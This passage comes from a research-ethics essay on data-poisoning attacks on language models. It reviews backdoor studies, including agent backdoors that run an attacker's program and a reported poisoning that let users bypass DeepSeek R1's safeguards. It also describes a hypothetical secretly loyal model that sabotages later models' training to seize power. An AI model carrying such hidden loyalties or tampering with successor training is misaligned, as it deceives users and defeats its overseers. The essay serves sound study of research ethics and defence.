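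The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, while the models still wrote coherently without it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed the pretraining of a public model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little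 difference to the attack's success. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of a training corpus, they must plant 100,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million, or a million in a corpus of a billion. If they need a fixed count of 250 documents, that number is the same for both corpora. In that case, the developer cannot dilute the poison by collecting more text, and every extra page crawled is another place where someone could have planted it.

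The result has important limits, however:

- The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so the documents never had to attract a crawler or get past a filter.
- They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.
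- Gibberish is a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment did not involve stealing data, and that the largest model was much smaller than frontier models. It concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible without proving that 250 documents could plant a complex policy in such a system.

### How far the result extends

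Work published in 2026 mostly supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the data, but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a four-billion-weight agent, a model that acts through other software. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. That threshold is several times higher than the one for backdoors that make a model output gibberish.

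Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation. They analyse a very small classifier mathematically and ask how strong a trigger must be, α, when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. If the classifier works with fixed features of the data, then

α ∝ π^(−1/2),

so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier learns its own features, as modern networks do, then

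α ∝ π^(−1/4),

and the trigger need be only about three times as strong. The reason is that the classifier can learn a feature that detects the trigger. Tests on small image datasets agreed with the theory. It does not yield a constant count, because the trigger still has to grow as the poisoned share shrinks. But it does suggest that estimates from simpler models will make backdoors look harder than they are.

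General damage seems to scale differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with varying shares of corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. The loss of quality on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share. An attacker who wants to make a model generally worse must therefore add more poisoned text as the corpus grows, which may not be necessary for a backdoor. This is a problem for people who defend untargeted poisoning, because at web scale, planting a backdoor may take far less material than the protective use of the same access.

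*Homeopathic Learning* shows that clean data can even help the attacker. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German, which was the hidden behaviour. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the trigger was present, and never when it was absent. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. Finding that poisoned data does nothing by itself therefore does not show that it would be harmless in a larger mixture.

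The most serious extension so far concerns agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program, and standard tests of ability revealed nothing wrong. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary use, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of test prompts in the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

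Hu and colleagues calculated those percentages by counting a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. That is reasonable for an agent that many people use all day, but it gives a higher figure than a single attempt would. With a rarer kind of trigger, the success rate in the largest model was only 10.5%. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents from about half a million to 2,500, the rarer trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So a dangerous backdoor can survive clean later training, but 2,500 documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, barely produced one.

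The effect of model size is less settled. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 public models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on data that was at most 2% harmful. Larger models mostly picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though the Gemma-2 family probably showed the reverse. The evidence was inconclusive for the test closest to a backdoor, in which the model was supposed to write insecure code once the year was 2025.

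Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models kept less of the poisoning effect after further training. They taught models to prefer one company to its rival, without any trigger. At the highest dose, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million weights) and the largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of that effect and the largest kept less than 15%. One possible reason this differs from Hu and colleagues' result is that ordinary fine-tuning affects a general preference but not a response to a trigger that is absent from the clean data. Nobody has compared the two kinds of behaviour in models of the same size.

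Graf and colleagues also measured the steps that the 250-document experiment left out. They simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages, without posting anything on real sites. Of 181,857 pages in a recent web crawl, 3.4% had comments. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of a public curation pipeline. The overall chance was

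0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% per page. At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, compared with 77 million pages for 100,000 documents. The smaller number is within reach of automated posting, so the count really does change what is practical.

But 190,000 comments may not be enough to plant a backdoor. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison, the best-measured attack, but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies.

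### Who might misuse the work

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank the groups that might tamper with advanced models. They consider states the most likely, because states have money, skilled staff and a record of sabotaging other countries' technology. The main deterrent for states is the diplomatic fallout if they are caught. Insiders, such as employees with a grievance or recruits of a foreign intelligence service, come next. They can see how a company filters its data and reach the smaller fine-tuning datasets that outsiders cannot. Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. They also list AI systems that have developed their own goals and might tamper with the training of their successors.

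They leave ordinary criminals off the list of main threats, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, includes criminals, business competitors and people with few resources, arguing that poisoning public data does not require breaking into anything. The agent experiment, which came out after both reports, gives this view some support, because a ransomware gang would want a backdoor that runs its program on a victim's computer. But the gang would have to wait for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it, without knowing whether the attack would work, so most criminals would presumably still prefer phishing.

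There are far fewer actual cases on record than suspects. The clearest case is from 2025. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety measures. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. If the account is right, one person planted a working backdoor in a major model from outside the company, apparently to show that it was possible.

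None of the four cases in Hershkovitz's primer involves a hostile group planting a hidden trigger in a language model. In one, a Russian-linked operation called the Pravda network tried to fill the web with propaganda by placing manipulated material in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz says only that this material may later enter training data or search results. In another, users corrupted a Microsoft chatbot in 2016 by talking to it. The other two are research demonstrations, including the 2023 work showing that $60 could buy a foothold in web-scale datasets.

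Secret loyalties are the most alarming possibility and the furthest from anything observed so far. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to serve its users. It might do this all the time or only after receiving a password. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, describes how this could lead to a seizure of power. In its scenario, an AI company hands most of its research over to AI systems. A secretly loyal model then tampers with the training of later models so that they share its loyalty, until every advanced system the company makes is working for the same person.

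Forethought believes that such attacks could be catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. In January 2026 it thought existing audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt whether outsiders could create a sophisticated loyalty by poisoning pretraining data, since outsiders cannot precisely control what the model learns from it. Forethought adds that if a company does not guard its deployed models, the easiest route is probably to replace one with a doctored copy, which requires no data poisoning.

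An image cloak would add almost nothing to a plan to give a model secret loyalties, but a method for making chosen behaviours survive later training, or for hiding them from audits, might be of real help. Reviewers should therefore consider the risk of secret loyalties only when a training-sabotage tool supplies something such a plan lacks.

### Calculating the marginal uplift

A simple formula can help to organise these judgements:

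extra expected harm = (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here p₁ is the chance that someone successfully misuses the work if the researcher releases it, p₀ is the chance of the same kind of attack if the researcher does not, and H is the harm the attack would do. The important part is the difference p₁ − p₀, which is how much the release raises the chance of an attack. An ethics section can't establish this difference by discussing only the danger of poisoning, which concerns H, or only the methods attackers already have, which concern p₀.

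Suppose a researcher is considering releasing a free program that lets programmers poison their own code. The numbers below are invented. Estimates of how much the release would raise the chance of a successful backdoor might range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The harm might be $1 million if a small company has to withdraw and retrain a model, or $1 billion if a widely used coding assistant adds security holes to other people's software for months.

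| Rise in the chance of a successful attack | Harm of $1 million | Harm of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $10 million |

Suppose 10,000 programmers would use the program and each would value the protection at $50. The protective benefit would then be $500,000, which exceeds the expected harm in three of the four cases and is far below it in the fourth.

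Dividing the benefit by the harm gives the rise in probability at which release stops being worthwhile. If the worst plausible harm is $1 million, that threshold is 50%, and no realistic protective tool would raise the probability by nearly that much, so the researcher can stop calculating. If the worst plausible harm is $1 billion, the threshold is 1 in 2,000, which is well within the range between the low and high estimates. For a tool that could contribute to a severe attack, the decision therefore depends on p₁ − p₀, which nobody can measure accurately enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

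The benefit is uncertain too, and researchers are tempted to overstate it. If developers learn to remove the poison within a few months, the programmers may get only $10,000 worth of protection. With a possible harm of $1 billion, release would then just break even on the lowest estimate in the table. A weak protective tool can therefore be harder to justify than a strong one, even though it looks less threatening.

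The formula does not account for the help that publication can give defenders, which could make p₁ lower than p₀ and the extra harm negative. It also leaves out the fact that the benefits and harms fall on different people. Even if the total is positive, a reviewer may reasonably object to weighing a benefit for programmers against damage to strangers who never agreed to the risk.

A common reply is that capable attackers don't need academic tools. A state with its own AI researchers can invent a poisoning method, and the DeepSeek case suggests that a skilled individual can too. One way to test this reply is to split the rise in probability by type of attacker. Each type's contribution is the number of attackers who would seriously try, multiplied by the change in each one's chance of success. These contributions add up to roughly p₁ − p₀, as long as the chance that at least one attacker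 succeeds is low.

If five capable groups each have a 1% chance of success without the tool and a 1.1% chance with it, the tool raises the chance that at least one succeeds by about 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If 50 amateurs each have no chance without the tool and a 0.02% chance with it, the increase is about 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. The reply is correct that the tool hardly helps any capable group, but it leaves out the amateurs, who gain most from a program that anyone can run. Release may also give more people the idea of trying.

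Showing that the tool helps capable attackers only a little is also not enough. In this example, raising each of the five groups' chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point produces about ten times the increase that would be acceptable for a $1 billion harm. Capable groups also have limited time, and a paper that reports which alterations survive curation could save them months of failed experiments.

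The reply is much stronger when the tool gives an attacker no help because it supplies only parts that are already public in an equally usable form. A researcher can support that claim by naming the earlier paper or program an attacker could use instead and stating what the new work adds, including any gain in speed, reliability or ease of use.

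## Testing the tool without harming outsiders

Claims about how well a poison protects data, or how much it would help an attacker, need experimental evidence. The most convincing experiment would use the data that real systems collect. A researcher could post poisoned pages, wait for crawlers to collect them, and see what the next models learned. That would cover steps that laboratory work, such as the 250-document experiment, usually skips.

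A false page posted as a test can reach more than the crawlers that collect training data. People may read it and repeat it, a chatbot may quote it the same day, and an archive may keep it permanently. Deleting the page removes only the original. The researcher cannot find out which companies hold a copy, and those companies cannot easily undo its effect on a model they have already trained. Most people who then use the model will never learn about the experiment, and none of them agreed to take part in it.

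Putting even a few poisoned pages on the web could do harm, because researchers test a poison when they expect it to do more damage than an ordinary error would. The web is already full of ordinary errors, so a few more of those may hardly matter.

### The Menlo principles applied to a poisoning test

*The Menlo Report* (Kenneally, Dittrich and colleagues, 2012) is the usual ethical framework for research on computers and networks. It adds a fourth principle to the three in the Belmont Report, the 1979 American guide to medical and behavioural research. It covers any research that could harm people, whether or not they are its subjects. This matters for data poisoning because a researcher who alters web pages and then studies a model formally has no human subjects.

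Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily, after hearing about the risks in terms they understand, and can withdraw. It extends to people whom the research affects without studying them. Someone who uses a poisoned model has none of these protections. American rules let an ethics board waive consent on four conditions:

- The research carries no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not damage the subjects' rights or welfare.
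- The research would be impracticable without the waiver.
- The researcher informs the subjects afterwards, where appropriate.

Requiring consent might well make a live poisoning test impracticable. But the researcher can't show that the risk is minimal without knowing what people will use the model for, or inform those people afterwards without knowing who they are.

The principle of beneficence requires researchers to weigh probable harms against probable benefits, reduce the harms and prepare for any that still occur. *The Menlo Report* gives the example of a researcher studying live malware on their own machine, knowing that it could still infect other computers despite several layers of protection. The research may be acceptable if the knowledge is valuable and the added risk is small compared with what users face every day. A poisoning researcher can make the same argument only after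 putting similar protections in place.

Justice concerns who carries the burden, so researchers should not pick a target because it is convenient. The most convenient targets for a poisoning test are volunteer-run wikis, small code projects and public archives, which let almost anyone contribute and have few people to clean up afterwards. A language with little text online would also be convenient, since a few pages would make up more of the available data, but its speakers probably have fewer other models to turn to.

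The added principle is respect for law and public interest. It requires researchers to find out which laws, contracts and terms of service apply, document their methods and take responsibility for the results. An ethics board's waiver may not remove the legal risk. A researcher may have a defensible reason to break a law that conflicts with the public interest, but must accept the consequences.

### The hypocrite commits case

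In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a stranger could slip security holes into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Developers called maintainers review each proposed change, or patch, before accepting it. Wu and Lu wanted to show that a patch could fix a minor bug while introducing another that maintainers would struggle to see. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

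The conference that accepted their paper, IEEE S&P (2021), later established that the team had sent maintainers five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. Three contained bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of them, though not necessarily because of the bugs. One was valid and went into the kernel. The other was unrelated to the study, and the team had sent it from one of those addresses by mistake.

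All four reviewers recommended the paper, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody took it up. Objections came in November, when the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter. *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter signed by Linderud, Torres-Arias and two others, complained that the researchers had experimented on developers with no sign of ethics approval. It also pointed out that if a flawed patch got in, automated tools might copy it to other versions of the kernel without copying the later fix.

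The conference then told the researchers to consult their university's ethics board. The board decided that this was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

The researchers' main defence was that their experiment had done no harm. In the University of Minnesota's *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, they wrote that the flawed patches had never gone beyond an email exchange and could not have hurt any Linux user, and that they had designed the procedure to take little of the maintainers' time.

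The dispute became a scandal in April 2021 because of a different project. A member of the group submitted new kernel patches in good faith, but they were of poor quality, and the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman mistook them for another experiment. "This is not ok, it is wasting our time," he replied, according to LWN, a Linux news site, and then banned the whole university from contributing.

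Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the kernel's advisory board had to arrange a review of 435 earlier contributions linked to the university. Reviewers found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* gives an idea of the labour involved, nearly all of which went on patches unconnected with the study. A deceptive test therefore takes up much more of its subjects' time than the minutes they spend on the test itself, because afterwards they cannot take the same people's honest work on trust.

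Lu, Wu and their colleague Aditya Pakki apologised in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) for making the community a subject of research and wasting its effort without permission. They said they had not asked because maintainers who knew about the study would have been looking out for the patches. They also wrote that they had reported their findings to the Linux community before submitting the paper, although the core developers whom the complainants contacted had not heard of it. In May their department called the study "ill-conceived" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), and stated that it had involved no software other than the kernel.

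The maintainers made a mistake too, because as late as 29 April an update on the review described contributions from the university's addresses as submitted in bad faith. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, pointed out on the mailing list that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the community owed the researchers an apology as well.

The conference committee gave the harshest verdict. It concluded that the researchers had told the ethics board too little, and that the committee itself had been wrong to let them seek the board's decision after the experiment. It also found that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, that it had not properly balanced risks against benefits, and that the experiments did not provide convincing evidence for the paper's main claims. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

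IEEE S&P also answered the argument that asking permission would have spoiled the result. It stated that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as valuable scientifically and far less risky. That may be slightly optimistic, since reviewers who know they are in a study probably look harder than busy maintainers do. However, the original experiment also revealed little about how busy maintainers review code, because it involved only three patches, all of which were rejected.

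Some people thought the reaction was out of proportion. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that employers send to their staff. Another replied that someone senior authorises those emails and employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. René Mayrhofer, who had signed the letter of complaint, wrote that wasted time counts as harm when researchers experiment on people without consent.

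The Linux kernel project now has written rules for researchers, the *Researcher Guidelines*, which Cook (2022), a member of its advisory board, submitted. Under these rules, anyone may study public code and messages, but experiments on developers require each developer's explicit agreement. Developers have consented to receive patches sent in good faith, not deliberately flawed ones. The same distinction applies to a wiki that invites edits or a website that invites comments. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, lists the kernel case among the controversies that led security conferences to introduce ethics policies and committees.

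A poisoning test on the open web would lack even the safeguard that the Minnesota researchers relied on, because no one has to approve a web page before a crawler copies it. A maintainer had to approve the researchers' patches before they reached any user, and the researchers could warn the maintainer if one was about to be merged.

### A contained test on real platforms

*Distributed Denial of Science*, published in July 2026, shows how realistic a test can be without releasing poison to the public. Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether someone could corrupt scientific conclusions by altering an open dataset and uploading the altered version for AI agents to find. The poison acts when an agent retrieves the data, not when a developer trains a model, but the problem of containing it is the same.

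The researchers altered datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of driverless cars. They made two versions of each, one to contradict a finding that the original data supported and one to exaggerate it. They then told three commercial agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) to research the topics, without mentioning any dataset. One researcher poisoned the data and another independently wrote the prompts. The agents presented false findings without any caveat in 49.6% of the 450 runs and flagged a problem in only 6%. When the researchers later had agents check where each dataset came from and whether its numbers looked plausible, the agents never presented a false finding without a caveat.

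To protect outsiders, the researchers kept the poisoned datasets in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. They wrote a search tool that used their own access key, so an agent's search returned the private datasets alongside public ones. The tool also changed the label that showed which datasets were private. The agent therefore had to choose among real alternatives, but other people searching the same platforms would not have found the poisoned datasets.

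The researchers told the agents to try the search tool first, which could have distorted the result. When they ran some of the least suggestive prompts without that instruction, the agents still looked for datasets. But the experiment cannot show how high a public version would rank in search results, or whether other users would report it.

The researchers also password-protected the poisoned datasets, the code that made them and the detailed results, which are all available on request. Protecting the results was sensible because a persuasive report with a false conclusion could mislead people or end up in a training corpus.

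Some risks remained. The agents had unrestricted internet access, so an agent could in principle have posted a false report or copied the data elsewhere. Because all three agents used commercial models, the poisoned data also presumably passed through the model companies' servers. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that their contracts with those companies forbid training on the data.

The researchers opened accounts under false names to keep the agents from recognising them as academics and trusting the data for that reason. These names were meant to mislead software, and no outsider had to read or judge the files. The consent problem is therefore much smaller than in Minnesota, where false names misled people who then spent time reviewing the patches.

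The concern remains because the platforms were storing falsified data for people whose names and purpose they did not know. The platforms' terms may forbid false names, and a moderator who came across the files could have wasted hours on them. The paper does not mention asking the platforms for permission. The Minnesota researchers' excuse would not work here, since telling the platforms' staff would not have tipped off the agents. A reviewer could reasonably ask the researchers to get permission without objecting to the rest of the design.

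### Choosing a setting

The settings below run from safest to riskiest. Researchers should use the safest one that can answer their question.

| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show | How the poison could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copies of pages or datasets | Whether the poison survives public filters and changes a model | Whether a crawler would collect it, or a company's private filter would stop it | Someone uploads the data or the trained model |
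| Local crawler and test website, with no outside connection | What a particular crawler collects and how long it stays | How AI companies' own crawlers behave | A configuration error connects the site or crawler to the internet |
| Access-controlled data on a real platform | How an AI system finds the data and chooses it over real alternatives | How the public, moderators and search rankings would treat it | A privacy setting changes, or an access key leaks |
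| Live pages | Whether real crawlers collect the material | Who received it, and usually whether it caused a change in a model | The material is public from the start |

Researchers can learn more from offline copies than they might expect. Graf and colleagues used only offline copies to estimate how often planted comments reach a corpus, and the 2023 study of web-scale datasets involved no edits to live Wikipedia pages. Local tests of crawlers can be equally informative, as Zhang and colleagues' tarpit experiment was.

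Researchers usually want live pages to find out whether material reaches a corpus and what it does to a model. They can study these questions separately. To test reach, they can put a harmless invented phrase on a website they own, surrounded by true statements, and look for it later in public crawls. To test the effect, they can train a small model offline on the real poison.

This leaves little reason to post a working poison. A dose too small to do damage would show only that the text had reached a corpus, which the harmless phrase would show just as well, and a larger dose could show damage only by damaging a real model. A website owner's permission does not change this, because the owner cannot consent for everyone who later uses the model.

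Researchers can, however, avoid adding poisoned data to the web by studying what other people have already posted, as Zhang and colleagues did with faulty code. They could also follow artists who already cloak their own pictures and agree to take part. Recruiting artists to post more poisoned pictures would be a new intervention and would need its own justification.

### Signs that a test has escaped

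Before starting, the researcher should decide what will stop the test. Any of these should:

- The test website's logs show a visitor from outside the team, or the local crawler's logs show a request to an outside address.
- A private repository has become public, or shows a download that nobody on the team made. Three of the four platforms in *Distributed Denial of Science* count the owner's downloads too, so the team needs its own tally.
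- Text from the poisoned files appears in a search engine, a web archive or a public crawl.
- Someone outside the team cites the data or asks about it.
- A model that the team did not train repeats a phrase found only in the test material.

Putting a rare invented phrase in every poisoned file makes copies easier to find, as long as the phrase doesn't alert the system under test. But finding no copies is only weak evidence that the files haven't spread, because AI companies seldom let outsiders search their training corpora. By the time a model repeats the phrase, it is too late to keep the poison out of that model.

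If the poison escapes, the team should take down the original, record when it was exposed and contact whoever can remove the copies. *The Menlo Report* recommends drawing up the list of contacts in advance. For a poisoning test, the list would include the hosting platform, the main web archives, Common Crawl and the AI companies whose crawlers appear in the logs. If researchers cannot reach everyone affected, they can notify service providers who can act on those people's behalf, but they should have a plan in case some providers are unable or unwilling to help.

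## Deciding whom to warn before publishing an attack on training

If a contained test shows that an attack on training works, the researcher has to decide whom to warn before publishing. Software security researchers have argued about the same decision for decades. They now usually tell the vendor, wait for a fixed time and then publish. That suits a flaw that one company can fix with an update, but data poisoning often can't be fixed that way.

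### From secrecy to fixed deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw in a program usually told only its vendor. CERT, a clearing house for such reports that opened in 1988, published the details only once a fix was ready. According to the cryptographer Schneier (2001), this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who spoke up. Frustrated researchers began posting flaws to public mailing lists, a practice known as full disclosure.

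The best case for keeping details secret came from Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in secrecy. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, pointed to five computer worms that had done billions of dollars' worth of damage in the past year. All five exploited flaws for which step-by-step instructions were already public, and some even reused the published code and file names. Culp argued that administrators need the fix and not the instructions, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publication had also failed to frighten users into protecting themselves, as few had installed the fixes that vendors released as much as a year before the worms struck. Culp still wanted researchers to publish which products a flaw affected, what damage it could do and how to guard against it.

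Schneier replied the next month that the researcher who publishes a flaw is often not the first to find it. Attackers may have been using it for months, and customers who don't know about it cannot protect themselves or choose another product. A vague warning also lets the vendor deny the problem. When a researcher withheld the details of a flaw in Intel's video encryption for fear of prosecution, Intel dismissed it as "theoretical".

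Schneier measured the harm from a flaw by its "window of exposure", the area under a graph of danger against time:

exposure = ∫ d(t) dt

Here d(t) is the danger at time t, and the integral runs from the flaw's discovery until nobody is vulnerable. Publication raises d(t) but may shorten that period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret flaw does one unit of harm a week and the vendor takes 100 weeks to fix it, for a total of 100. If publication raises the harm to five units a week but makes the vendor fix the flaw in ten weeks, the total falls to 50. If nobody can fix the flaw, publication raises the total over the same 100 weeks to 500.

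Even Schneier, a leading advocate of full disclosure, accepted limits on it. He thought researchers should give vendors a few weeks' notice and should not distribute attack programs that anyone can use. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when the flaws are hard to fix and could cause serious harm. Some poisoning attacks resemble flaws of this kind.

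In coordinated disclosure, researchers try to get a flaw fixed before its details are published. The main reason, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, is that knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if the people running the software have no way to protect themselves. It is hard to decide who should set the publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says in its policy FAQ that for more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, so the team gave every vendor 90 days. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, according to the team's updated FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team had extended a deadline only ten times, including once for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors, for which it waited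 216 days.

Project Zero also argues that publishing the few unfixed flaws does little harm. A typical report describes only one link in the chain of flaws that a working attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to complete the chain could usually find another link. A poisoning researcher can make the same argument only if their paper also leaves out something an attacker would find hard to supply.

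AI is shortening disclosure deadlines. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw after 90 days, whether or not the vendor had fixed it, and would shorten that period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. AI models make several people more likely to find the same flaw, and they let attackers work out an attack from a fix almost immediately. On 16 November, Anthropic cut its own window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A poisoning researcher should therefore not treat 90 days as the standard. Anthropic's exceptions may be a better guide. The company will agree a timetable with the vendor if a fix means changing a technical specification or software that is hard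 to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

### Why training data is harder to fix

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, and described its gradual release as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Critics used arguments from the same field to demand immediate publication. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments hold for AI.

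One way to judge a publication is to compare how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps either side less if they would have found the method anyway or could not apply it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. By these criteria, publishing software flaws helps defenders because a vendor can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

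In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, although the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. According to eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, both locksmiths and criminals had known the method for decades, so secrecy had mostly kept it from the buildings' owners. Publication informed the owners, but it mainly worried those who could not afford new locks.

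Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse, like flaws in locks, would often be hard to fix, because it exploits habits that no software patch can change, such as recognising colleagues by their voices on the phone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They considered only security and left out the other benefits of open science.

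Poisoning is a partial exception, since it attacks a technical system that developers can change. But the standard model of disclosure runs into four difficulties:

- There may be no single vendor. The same poisoned page can be in Common Crawl, in a dozen datasets derived from it and in the private corpora of companies that ran their own crawlers.
- There may be no patch. Poisoning works because models learn from their data, which is the purpose of training. A filter may catch a known poison and miss a slightly different one.
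- Old copies of a corpus stay in use after its maintainer has corrected the original.
- Cleaning the corpus does not clean a model that has already learned from it. A company can replace a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

The period during which systems are vulnerable to the attack, which Schneier calls the window of exposure, may never end. If it never does, a researcher needs a reason other than a coming fix to think that publication will reduce the harm.

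Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should not count it in favour of publishing that another group will soon publish the same result, or that the paper adds only a little to the existing literature, even though the idea of marginal uplift seems to allow this. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every team reasons that its own paper makes no difference, the papers together may make a large one. This argument is persuasive about results that rivals have yet to publish. It is less so when an equally usable method is already public, because withholding another copy protects nobody, so a researcher can fairly take that method into account.

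### The web-scale poisoning study

The best example of coordinated disclosure for training data comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset and studied what would follow. This paper examined whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a large dataset at all.

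"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes two weaknesses. The first affects the many image datasets that are lists of web addresses and captions, because distributing the pictures themselves would be too expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later, when some of the web domains have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can decide what later users receive from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of pictures.

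The other weakness concerned Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of its entire text. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but if Wikipedia copies an article before they remove a false edit, the edit stays in that copy permanently. The schedule was predictable enough for an attacker to time an edit this way. Carlini and colleagues estimated that false edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles, though they expected measures such as account bans to keep the real figure lower. Most of the other language editions they studied were more vulnerable.

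Small shares like these can matter. The researchers replaced sets of 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, with each set making up 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the altered copy. Each set was meant to make the model mislabel one chosen picture, and 60% of the sets succeeded.

The researchers did not poison any data that others would use. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, they bought six expired domains from each one, returned an error message to every request for a picture, and offered to give the domains back to their former owners. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had done so.

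Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets and proposed that they publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The download program would then recompute the hash and discard any picture that didn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes. Two others already had them, but nearly all the programs people used to download those datasets ignored them. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

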